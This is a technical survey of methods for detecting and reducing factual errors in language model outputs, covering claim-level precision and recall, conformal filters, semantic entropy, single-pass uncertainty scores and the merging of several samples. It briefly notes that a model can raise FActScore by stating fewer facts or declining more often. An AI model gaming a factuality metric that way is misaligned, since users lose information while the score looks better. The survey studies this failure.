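Take the output "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won three Nobel Prizes and was married to Pierre Curie." The splitter should produce four claims, about her birthplace, birth year, prizes and marriage. A search finds that she won two prizes, so three of the four claims are supported. With K set to 5, the original and some possible revisions score:

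| Output | Supported claims | Precision | Recall up to 5 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Claim about prizes deleted | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "Three" corrected to "two" | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Only her birthplace kept | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Precision gives the last three outputs the same perfect score, although one of them contains a single fact.

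Each step can fail. If the output had correctly described Curie as the first person to win two Nobel Prizes, a splitting error might turn this into "Curie was the first person to win a Nobel Prize", a false claim that was not in the output. Claims can also depend on one another. If an output describes an invented film and names its director and year, that one invention produces several unsupported claims and lowers the score several times.

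Retrieval fails when the evidence is on a page that nobody consults. Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong, typically because the information was missing from the subject's own page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention the paper. In seven other cases the annotators inferred that a claim was wrong because the pages they checked did not mention it. For example, the pages on the actress Julia Faye and the 1934 film *Cleopatra* do not mention each other. That inference is reasonable for a major film role but much weaker for a charitable donation, another of the claims they rejected.

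Sources can also conflict. In one case, a film's Wikipedia article listed one award in a table but several in the text. FactReasoner, the checker used in *FACTCORRECTOR*, handles conflicts by weighing the evidence together. It gives each claim a starting probability of 0.5 and each passage from a reliable source 0.99. A second model estimates which passages support or contradict each claim and each other. FactReasoner combines these estimates into a final probability for every claim, so several consistent passages can outweigh a mistaken one. This method only helps if the sources are independent, since five websites that copied the same error would look like five pieces of evidence.

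Carnerero-Cano and colleagues pass the doubtful claims and the evidence against the false ones to another model, which rewrites the output. The cycle repeats until factual precision reaches a target or stops rising. In their example, a rewrite raises precision from 0.42 to 0.93, partly by removing a claim that the checker could not verify. Deleting a false claim can therefore help reach the target as much as correcting it.

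### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

A user may want to know how far to trust the text that survives a check. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a filter with a statistical guarantee. It needs a calibration set of n outputs whose claims have scores for how well supported they seem and labels for whether they are true. For each output, find the highest score of any false claim, V. A threshold at V would remove every false claim from that output. Arrange the n values of V from lowest to highest, and use as the general threshold the one in position

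k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate the user accepts and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The filter deletes every claim in a new output that does not score above this threshold. The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the new output could equally well have been any member of the calibration set. Its V is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ordering, and the chance that it is no higher than the threshold is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof holds for any scoring method, even a useless one. A bad score gives many false claims high values, which raises the threshold, and the filter then meets the guarantee by deleting nearly everything.

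The guarantee has three limits. An output counts as a success even if the filter has removed every claim. "True" means true according to whoever labelled the calibration set. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it may not hold for every topic. A filter with a 90% target could be right 98% of the time about famous people and 60% about obscure ones. In 2024, Cherian and colleagues extended the guarantee to subgroups of prompts.

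Chen and colleagues tested the filter with calibration sets that did not match the outputs. They first calibrated it on answers by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by smaller open models. The share of filtered answers without a false claim often fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano, and reliability dropped sharply. Putting the same proportion of false claims in the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty, and an operator would have to know the proportion in advance. The second test was harsher than ordinary use because the inserted errors were deliberately convincing, but the first test only changed the model.

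*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures how much the filter deletes when its assumptions hold. The paper tests Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, with evidence from repeated searches. Without the filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, 96% to 97% were, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. It kept more with less strict targets.

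*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), by the same authors, repeats the test with a system in which the model decides when to search again. These are the results for a 95% target:

| Model and questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
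| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

On Natural Questions with GPT-6 Luna, only 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, which is below the target. The filter still met the target overall because 83% of all answers were empty and counted as successes, which raised the success rate to about 98%.

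Two features of the experiments inflate the losses. Each calibration set had 30 answers, so for a 95% target k is also 30, and the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in the set. One badly scored claim can then eliminate most answers. For a 90% target k is 28, so the answers with the two highest-scoring false claims no longer affect the threshold. The score is also crude, because it multiplies the similarity between a search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim. A claim that Curie won three Nobel Prizes closely resembles a passage that says she won two. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which uses a different method on reasoning problems, reports 90% factuality with close to 80% of the claims kept. The amount lost therefore depends mostly on how well the score separates true claims from false ones, which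 is the original detection problem.

### What a check cannot add

Filtering cannot make an answer more complete, and a detector that marks tokens or judges claims is not designed to. Min, Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts or declining more often. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and the score ignores these cases. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They report this separately for answers that were sufficient before filtering, so that information missing from the original answer does not count against the filter.

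Recall up to K penalises short answers, but it counts true claims regardless of which ones they are. If a drug has ten known side effects and two outputs each list a different five, both score a perfect 1 when K is 5. An output with five true but trivial remarks about the drug would also score 1. The measure cannot identify a missing side effect because it has no list of what a complete answer would contain.

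A source document could provide such a list. A checker could split the document into claims and look for each one in the output. The detectors described here all start from the output instead. Without a document, the missing claims have to come from a new search or from the model's other outputs.

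## The view that several outputs must be compared, and whether one can stand in for them

Comparing an output with others from the same model can also help to detect errors in it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why with two unfinished sentences. A model should almost always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but after "John Smith is a" it has to guess the profession. A single output doesn't show that the model is guessing, because "John Smith is a carpenter" reads as confidently as "Lionel Messi is a footballer". The guessing shows in the model's distribution of answers, which a user can sample by asking the same question repeatedly. Over ten answers about each man, the model should keep calling Messi a footballer but give Smith different professions.

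Researchers often call such guesses confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, and that are therefore arbitrary or vary between samples. The case for comparing outputs is strongest for these errors.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT needs only text, so it works on models that return neither token probabilities nor hidden states. The model first writes a main response at temperature zero. It then answers the same prompt again at temperature 1, 20 times in the original experiment. The detector compares each sentence of the main response with these samples and gives it a higher score the less they agree with it. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to make the comparison:

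| Version | How it scores a sentence |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample and subtracts the average similarity from 1 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from each sample, and counts the answers that differ |
| n-gram | Fits a simple word-frequency model to all the outputs and measures how improbable the sentence is under it |
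| Entailment | Estimates how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence, and averages the results |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and averages the replies, with "no" as 1, "yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5 |

Suppose the main response places Marie Curie's birth in Kraków. If 13 of the 20 samples give Warsaw, six give Kraków and the reply about the last one is unclear, the prompt version scores the sentence at (13 + 0.5)/20, or 0.675.

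The prompt version treats silence as disagreement. If the main response correctly adds that Curie was married to Pierre Curie, but only four samples mention the marriage, the other 16 count as "no". The true sentence then scores 0.8, which is worse than the invented birthplace. The entailment version is meant to count only contradictions, but its formula leaves out the neutral class:

P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(c)),

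where c and e are the entailment model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. When a sample does not mention the marriage, both scores should be low, and the result depends on which happens to be lower.

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 40% of the sentences to have major inaccuracies, 33% to have minor ones and 27% to be accurate. Detecting the inaccurate sentences from GPT-3's own token probabilities gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a random detector. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better, but it needed 20 more passages of about 185 tokens each for every passage it checked. An unusually high share of the test sentences, nearly three quarters, contain errors, and precision would be lower on text with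 fewer errors.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one response, while semantic entropy gives a single number for the whole set of outputs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a fuller version appeared in *Nature* the next year (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation in three steps.

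The method first samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, and then groups them by meaning. An entailment model tests whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a meaning only if each implies the other. The procedure takes the answers in turn, adding each to an existing group if it matches and otherwise starting a new group. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. If it asks where Marie Curie was born, "She was born in Warsaw" implies "She was born in Poland", but the reverse does not hold, so the two answers should go into separate groups even though both are true.

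The third step calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the probability of group C. If the token probabilities are available, the method can estimate p(C) from the probabilities of the outputs in the group. The discrete version uses only the share of samples that fall into it. If ten samples divide into groups of seven, two and one, the discrete semantic entropy is

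−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Other divisions of ten samples give:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.61 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Long answers need an extra procedure, because two paragraphs rarely have the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues tested one on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but were not widely covered online. They extracted 150 factual claims and labelled each one true or false. Regenerating each sentence did not work well, because one version might describe the person's family and another the person's profession. Such variation reflects uncertainty about which fact comes next, not about the facts themselves. They therefore turned each claim into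 questions it might answer, such as "When was this person born?", and calculated the semantic entropy of the answers. This procedure checks the claims in one biography and does not look for facts that other versions would have included.

The Oxford group that developed semantic entropy does not claim that it detects every error. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post accompanying the paper, notes that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every way of being wrong, and that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar said that the method will not catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

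### Two models that print the same answer

Suppose two models are each asked ten times where Marie Curie was born. The first model's answer is Warsaw every time, while the second's is Warsaw seven times, Kraków twice and Paris once. The greedy output of both may well be "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A detector that receives only the question and this text must give both outputs the same score. Semantic entropy, computed from the ten samples, is 0 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

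If two models write the same true sentence, a detector that uses only text gives both answers the same score. This limit is real but easy to exaggerate, because a perfect detector would do the same: the sentence is true whichever model wrote it. Comparing several samples adds information about the model. Over many questions, a model whose answers vary is likely to be wrong more often, which is useful to know when nobody can check the fact itself.

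The example also leaves out the token probabilities and hidden states that a single pass produces along with the text. The second model gave "Warsaw" a lower probability, and its hidden states may differ too. Whether one output can stand in for ten depends on how much of the information gained by comparing the ten is also in one output's probabilities and hidden states.

### The argument for the most probable output

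Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the need for several outputs comes from the choice of scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probabilities earns the best average grade. The usual choice is the logarithmic score, −log p(outcome), which leads to entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Entropy depends on the probability of every possible output, so in practice researchers have to estimate it from sampled outputs.

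The zero-one score considers only the most probable output, y\*. With this rule, the uncertainty in the model's choice of output is

1 − p(y\*),

which depends on a single probability. Taking −log p(y\*) instead ranks answers in the same order. An exact search for y\* would have to consider every possible sequence of tokens, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with the greedy output. They call the result G-NLL, short for greedy negative log-likelihood:

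G-NLL = −Σₜ log(highest token probability at step t).

G-NLL is the sequence log-probability of the greedy output with its sign reversed. Other researchers had already used nearly the same quantity as a baseline, so Aichberger and colleagues mainly contributed a justification for it. Their justification implies that the score should not be divided by the length of the output, as it is in perplexity, and that the output should be the greedy one. When they scored a randomly sampled answer instead, detection was clearly worse. Many users receive sampled answers, so using G-NLL for them requires generating an additional, greedy answer.

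The probability of the most likely output is also easier to estimate than entropy. Rare outputs contribute to entropy, and ten samples may miss them. Aichberger and colleagues compared the two estimates on 2,000 artificial distributions with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs of four tokens, small enough to calculate the true values. Greedy decoding usually found an output whose probability was close to the highest, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied substantially.

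They then tested six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, Google queries and simple arithmetic problems. The competing methods used ten samples each, at whichever temperature had worked best on separate questions. Over all settings, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the others. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and labelling method. The averages below, calculated from the published results, show where the scores differ:

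| Method | Short answers, labelled by word overlap | Short answers, labelled by a model | Full sentences, labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The difference between the methods is small everywhere, and much smaller than the effect of the labels or the length of the answer. The result shows that when questions are short, ten outputs grouped by meaning may add little information beyond the probability of a single output, but it does not establish that one output is better than ten.

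### One meaning in several wordings

G-NLL measures the probability of a wording, but users usually care about the probability of a meaning. Suppose a model gives the meaning "she was born in Warsaw" a probability of 0.7, split equally over five wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.14, so whichever one the model outputs gets a score of −log 0.14 = 1.97. On another question, the most probable meaning has a probability of 0.3 but can be worded in only one way, so the answer gets a score of −log 0.3 = 1.20. G-NLL therefore ranks the second answer as more certain, although its meaning is less than half as probable.

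The printed answer can also be misleading. If "Kraków" in the first example has a probability of 0.2 and only one wording, it is the most probable output, even though Warsaw is a far more probable meaning. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it might still print a Warsaw sentence, but the theory behind G-NLL is about the most probable output, which here is the wrong city. Ten samples would probably show that most answers mean Warsaw.

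Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL does not account for meaning. The corresponding measure for meanings would use the probability of the most probable group of outputs with the same meaning, but estimating that probability requires several outputs, as semantic entropy does. They leave open whether it can be estimated with less computation.

Discrete semantic entropy was better than G-NLL on full sentences for three of the six models, but on average G-NLL did not fall behind, even though full sentences allow more wordings. A likely reason is that AUROC measures only the ranking. If every answer in a test has about five equally likely wordings, all the probabilities fall by a similar factor and the order hardly changes. The number of wordings becomes a serious problem when it varies widely between answers, as it might in a mixture of one-word replies and explanations.

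### Predicting the entropy from one pass

Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one output. For each training question, they save a hidden state from the model's greedy answer. They then sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate the discrete semantic entropy of those ten. They label this entropy "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible, and train a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training requires sampling many answers, but it does not require knowing the correct ones.

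The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well with the hidden state of the question's last token, so an operator could decide not to answer a question before the model generates anything. This also means that much of the signal concerns the question, not the particular answer.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama-2-7B did very well even at early layers. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which have few possible meanings for an answer, so the entropy tends to be low. The probes could therefore succeed by recognising the type of question rather than by detecting uncertainty. A separate experiment gives better evidence that they respond to uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy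 rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well these entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness detect wrong answers. On the datasets used for training, the two types did about equally well, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.03 on average. On new datasets, the entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. This may be because a probe trained on correctness learns which subjects in its training set are difficult, which does not carry over to other datasets.

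Entropy probes save computation but were slightly less accurate than semantic entropy calculated from ten samples. Some loss is to be expected, since the probe predicts semantic entropy from one hidden state instead of measuring it across samples, and its training labels reduce the entropy to two levels. The loss may be acceptable to an operator who would otherwise run no check, because calculating semantic entropy multiplies the computation for an answer five- to tenfold.

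In these experiments, Kossen and colleagues also used a one-output likelihood score as a baseline, but they divided it by the length of the answer. Aichberger and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for doing this or for leaving out one-output scores. Some of the early advantage of sampling methods may therefore be due to weak baselines.

### One output against six

Qiao and colleagues provide the most detailed direct comparison. Their method, Lowest Span Confidence (LSC), uses the least probable pair of neighbouring words in one greedy output. Semantic entropy used six further samples and a second model to compare their meanings. Each cell of the table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, first for LSC and then for semantic entropy. An answer counts as correct here if a similarity model rates it at least 0.9 similar to a reference answer.

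| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.63 / 75.25 | 82.63 / 79.73 | 83.99 / 75.48 | 83.47 / 80.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.27 / 79.39 | 82.21 / 80.65 | 67.28 / 60.13 | 72.96 / 60.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.26 / 67.22 | 83.56 / 76.65 | 80.00 / 72.77 | 73.98 / 70.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.40 / 84.90 | 89.44 / 78.67 | 80.42 / 64.59 | 77.22 / 70.47 |

LSC scores higher than semantic entropy in 14 of the 16 comparisons and trails only slightly in the other two. With Llama-2-7B, for example, semantic entropy leads by 0.62 points on Natural Questions, while LSC leads by 8.51 points on SQuAD. LSC also scores higher than EVSE, a 2026 refinement of semantic entropy, in 13 of the 16 comparisons. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, LSC beats EVSE in 22 of 32 comparisons, so its advantage extends to more than one model size.

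The large differences on SQuAD and CoQA are the least reliable part of this evidence, because LSC may score well there by detecting long answers instead of errors. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where this problem is probably smaller, LSC and semantic entropy perform similarly for Llama and Qwen, but LSC performs clearly better for Gemma and Mistral.

The sampling settings may also have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Qiao and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens at every step, which makes samples agree sooner and can hide rare alternatives. They also drew six samples instead of the usual ten. Their comparison does not test G-NLL as Aichberger and colleagues define it, because they divide the score by length, which makes it rank answers exactly as perplexity does. They also did not run the sampling methods on RAGTruth and FELM, their two sets of mostly longer answers.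 The results support using one output for short questions, but they leave open whether one output is enough for biographies or reports.

### How many samples are enough

If ten samples are too few to measure semantic entropy well, comparing it with a single-output method may reflect the quality of the estimate more than the value of comparing several outputs. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. They treated the entropy of 100 samples as the true value and found that discrete semantic entropy estimated from ten samples was too low on average.

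This happens because a small set of samples can miss some meanings altogether. An alternative answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. If the sampled answers all agree, the measured entropy is 0, as it would be for a model that always gave answers with the same meaning. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrowed their solution.

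The correction uses the number of meanings that appear exactly once. If there are many of these, the samples have probably missed others. With n samples, k observed meanings and f of them seen once, a standard estimate of the total number of meanings is

kn/(n − f).

For groups of seven, two and one, this gives 3 × 10/9, or 3.3 meanings instead of 3. The next step scales down the observed shares by the same ratio to leave room for the unseen meanings. It also gives more weight to rare meanings, because a sample could easily have missed them. The entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.00. McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with one based on how similar the answers are. The combined estimate had a smaller average squared error than the usual one for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

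The correction also detected wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy, and so did the estimated number of meanings alone. But if ten samples all agree, no meaning appears only once, so there is no basis for inferring unseen meanings and the count-based estimate stays at one. Many questions tie at this estimate when there are few samples. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy is 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they don't, so it cannot rank the questions on which they agree. A token-probability score distinguishes these questions on a continuous scale, which may help explain why one output often does so well.

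*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by varying the number of samples per question. Its method starts with one answer and estimates how many different meanings the model's answers to the question are likely to have. It updates this estimate after each new answer and stops when the remaining uncertainty about the entropy falls below a threshold. An easy question may need only one or two samples, which leaves more for difficult ones.

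The method also samples in a way meant to produce answers that differ in meaning. It finds a word in an existing answer whose removal would change the meaning, replaces it with one of the three most probable alternatives, and lets the model continue from there. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it would be more likely to replace "Warsaw" than "was". This produces rare answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method gives less weight to answers whose substituted token was less probable.

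These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of samples for the adaptive method is an average.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 2 samples | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.642 | 0.825 |
| Adaptive method, 2 samples | 0.738 | 0.855 | 0.753 | 0.913 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.756 | 0.866 | 0.741 | 0.930 |
| Adaptive method, 5 samples | 0.799 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.942 |

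With two samples, the adaptive method does almost as well as ordinary semantic entropy with five, and slightly better on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues estimate that it needs about half as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy for comparable results when the budget is small. On TriviaQA with two samples, the better statistical estimate accounts for about 0.04 of the gain. Adapting the number of samples and choosing them deliberately account for the rest.

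However, the labels favour methods that measure variation. Sun et al. sampled three answers to each question and labelled the question a hallucination if any of them was wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the question has a 66% chance of receiving this label (1 − 0.7³), even though the greedy answer may be right every time. The test therefore measures whether the model is reliably right, which is close to what semantic entropy estimates. Aichberger et al., Kossen et al. and Qiao et al. instead labelled the greedy answer. Because the labels differ, it is unsafe to compare the adaptive method's scores with those of LSC or G-NLL. The choice of method also depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know whether to trust one printed answer needs a method tested on labels for the greedy answer, while a company deciding whether a model can handle a type of question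 may prefer one tested on labels for several samples.

### Uncertainty without the rival answers

For short factual questions, one pass can estimate a model's uncertainty about as well as a handful of samples, with much less compute. But it may omit information that the samples contain. Suppose the printed answer has a probability of 0.7 and only one possible wording. The remaining 0.3 could be split between two other answers with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, or among thirty with 0.01 each. G-NLL is 0.36 in both cases, while the entropy is 0.80 in the first and 1.63 in the second. An entropy probe might distinguish the two cases, but it also returns a single number, so it would not identify Kraków as an alternative to Warsaw.

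Full token probabilities are a partial exception. At the position where the model printed "Warsaw", they may show "Kraków" as the second choice, and for a one-word answer this is nearly as good as a second sample. In a longer answer, the alternative at one position may be only a different way to begin the same sentence. In a list of a drug's side effects, it may be the first syllable of another real side effect, or of one the model would have mentioned later anyway. Checking this requires generating another output by having the model continue from that token, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.

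A single uncertainty score may be enough to decide whether an answer needs checking, but even a perfect estimate of how much the other outputs differ would not show what those outputs claim.

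## True claims spread over several outputs, and how they are assembled

The other outputs matter most when they contain true claims missing from the one shown to the user, since no detector can add these claims to the answer. Several methods try to recover them by combining outputs.

### Perfect detection on an incomplete answer

Suppose a complete answer to a question consists of five facts, A to E, and a model answers the question three times. The first output contains A, B, C and a falsehood, f. The second contains A, B, D and another falsehood, g. The third contains A, C, D, E and a falsehood, h. A user could keep:

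| What the user keeps | True facts | Falsehoods | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | A, B, C | f | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Output 1 after perfect detection | A, B, C | none | 1 | 0.60 |
| Claims found in all three outputs | A | none | 1 | 0.20 |
| Claims found in at least two | A, B, C, D | none | 1 | 0.80 |
| Every claim | A, B, C, D, E | f, g, h | 0.63 | 1 |
| Every claim after perfect detection | A, B, C, D, E | none | 1 | 1 |

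Recall here is the share of the five facts that the user ends up with. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall in real answers by comparing them with a list of facts taken from retrieved documents.

Perfect detection on the first output leaves three of the five facts. Keeping every claim that occurs in at least two outputs leaves four facts and no false claims, without judging whether any claim is true. This rule loses E because E occurs only once, as do the three false claims, and counting cannot distinguish E from them. Recovering E requires running a detector on the claims from all three outputs. Every counting rule would have kept the false claim f if all three outputs had contained it, and neither counting nor detection could have supplied E if all three had omitted it.

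The effect of a counting rule depends on how often the model includes a claim. If each of five samples includes it with probability q, the chance that at least two do is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴.

| Chance that one output includes the claim | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

If a model includes a true fact in 30% of its outputs and an invented detail in 5%, keeping only claims that appear in at least two of five outputs makes the fact more likely to appear than in a single output and the invented detail less likely, so precision and recall can both rise. Requiring three outputs makes both less likely to appear. A mistake that the model makes 60% of the time becomes more common under either rule. With a minimum of two, any claim the model includes more than about 13% of the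 time becomes more common, whether it is true or false.

Filtering single outputs tends to produce short answers. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a probe removed doubtful claims from individual outputs, and a second model joined the remaining claims into training texts. Training a Mistral model on these texts raised the share of supported claims in its biographies from 30% to 77%, but the average number of claims per biography fell from 63 to 10.5, and the number of supported claims fell from roughly 19 to 8. Filtering is not the only cause of this drop, because the experiment also capped the number of claims in each training text.

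### Atomic Self-Consistency

*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) turned the counting rule into a method. It splits 50 outputs into sentences, which it uses in place of claims to save computation. It then clusters sentences with similar meanings and discards clusters with too few members. The model that wrote the outputs combines the longest sentence from each remaining cluster into one answer. For questions whose answer is a list, the method clusters the items by spelling and prints one item from each cluster that is large enough.

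The experiments used ChatGPT and Llama 2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they allow a direct comparison between filtering one output and merging many. These are ChatGPT's results on QAMPARI, a set of questions with long lists of correct answers:

| Method | Items listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One output, filtered by agreement with the others | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
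| One output, filtered using Wikipedia | 4.4 | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| The most consistent whole output | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Items from all outputs, filtered using Wikipedia | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Both ways of filtering one output raised precision and lowered recall, while merging raised both. Choosing the most consistent whole output raised recall nearly as much as merging did. The method in the last row is closest to running a detector on the claims from all the outputs. It had the highest recall but the lowest precision, because its Wikipedia check accepted an item if any one of five retrieved passages seemed to support it. Pooling 50 outputs gives a detector many more false items to reject, so a weak detector lets more of them through than it would with a single output.

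Thirukovalluru and colleagues also calculated the recall of a perfect selector, which would keep every correct item that appeared in any output. It was 13.9% with one output, 24.5% with five and 40.1% with 50, which is strong evidence that true claims are spread over a model's outputs. Atomic Self-Consistency achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several short answers, the merged texts contained 44.1% of the reference answers, compared with 37.1% for single outputs. But choosing the same number of clusters at random gave 42.6%, so on this test most of the gain came from including more material rather than from selecting what the outputs agreed on. The measure does not penalise false statements.

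The final merging step may also have added facts, because its prompt includes the instruction to "add any missing details". In one worked example in the prompt, the question is who played Nathan in *The Young and the Restless*. The supplied sentences name Randy Brooks and Lazarre-White, but the example answer begins with Nathan Purdee, whom they don't mention. Some of the measured recall may therefore come from the model's memory at this step.

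### Integrative Decoding

Integrative Decoding combines outputs without splitting them into claims. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, first sample several answers. For each one they build a new input that contains the question, that answer and the question again. The model processes all these inputs in parallel and writes a single new answer. At each step it picks the token v with the highest value of

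Σⱼ log p(v | question, answer j, question, text so far).

This is equivalent to multiplying the token's probabilities across the inputs. Suppose three copies of the model have reached "Marie Curie was born in". Two have an answer naming Warsaw in their input, and they assign probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 to "Warsaw" and 0.05 and 0.08 to "Kraków". The third has an answer naming Kraków in its input, and it assigns 0.30 to "Warsaw" and 0.65 to "Kraków". The products are 0.23 for "Warsaw" and 0.003 for "Kraków", so all three copies continue with "Warsaw".

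Multiplying probabilities gives a low score to a true claim that only one answer contains. A drug's side effect with a probability of 0.60 in one copy and 0.02 in the other two has a product of 0.00024. Another side effect with a probability of only 0.10 in every copy has a product of 0.001 and ranks higher.

The table compares outputs from greedy decoding with those from Integrative Decoding. The first task is to list five achievements of a computer scientist. The second, LongFact, requires answers that are often longer than a thousand tokens, and its recall is the number of true facts divided by 128.

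| Model | Correct achievements out of 5 | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 88.1% → 89.0% | 75.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3 | 1.28 → 2.00 | 90.0% → 92.2% | 70.7% → 77.7% |
| Mistral | 0.93 → 1.11 | 91.2% → 91.8% | 61.1% → 68.5% |

The improvement varies widely between models, and even the best result leaves three of the five achievements wrong or missing. On LongFact, recall rose more than precision, so the new answers were longer as well as slightly more accurate. Other ways of combining outputs often lost material. When Cheng and colleagues put all the samples into one prompt and asked Llama 3 to extract the facts, recall on LongFact fell from 70.7% to 46.1%. Integrative Decoding requires control over how the model chooses each token, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

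### Consensus Graphs

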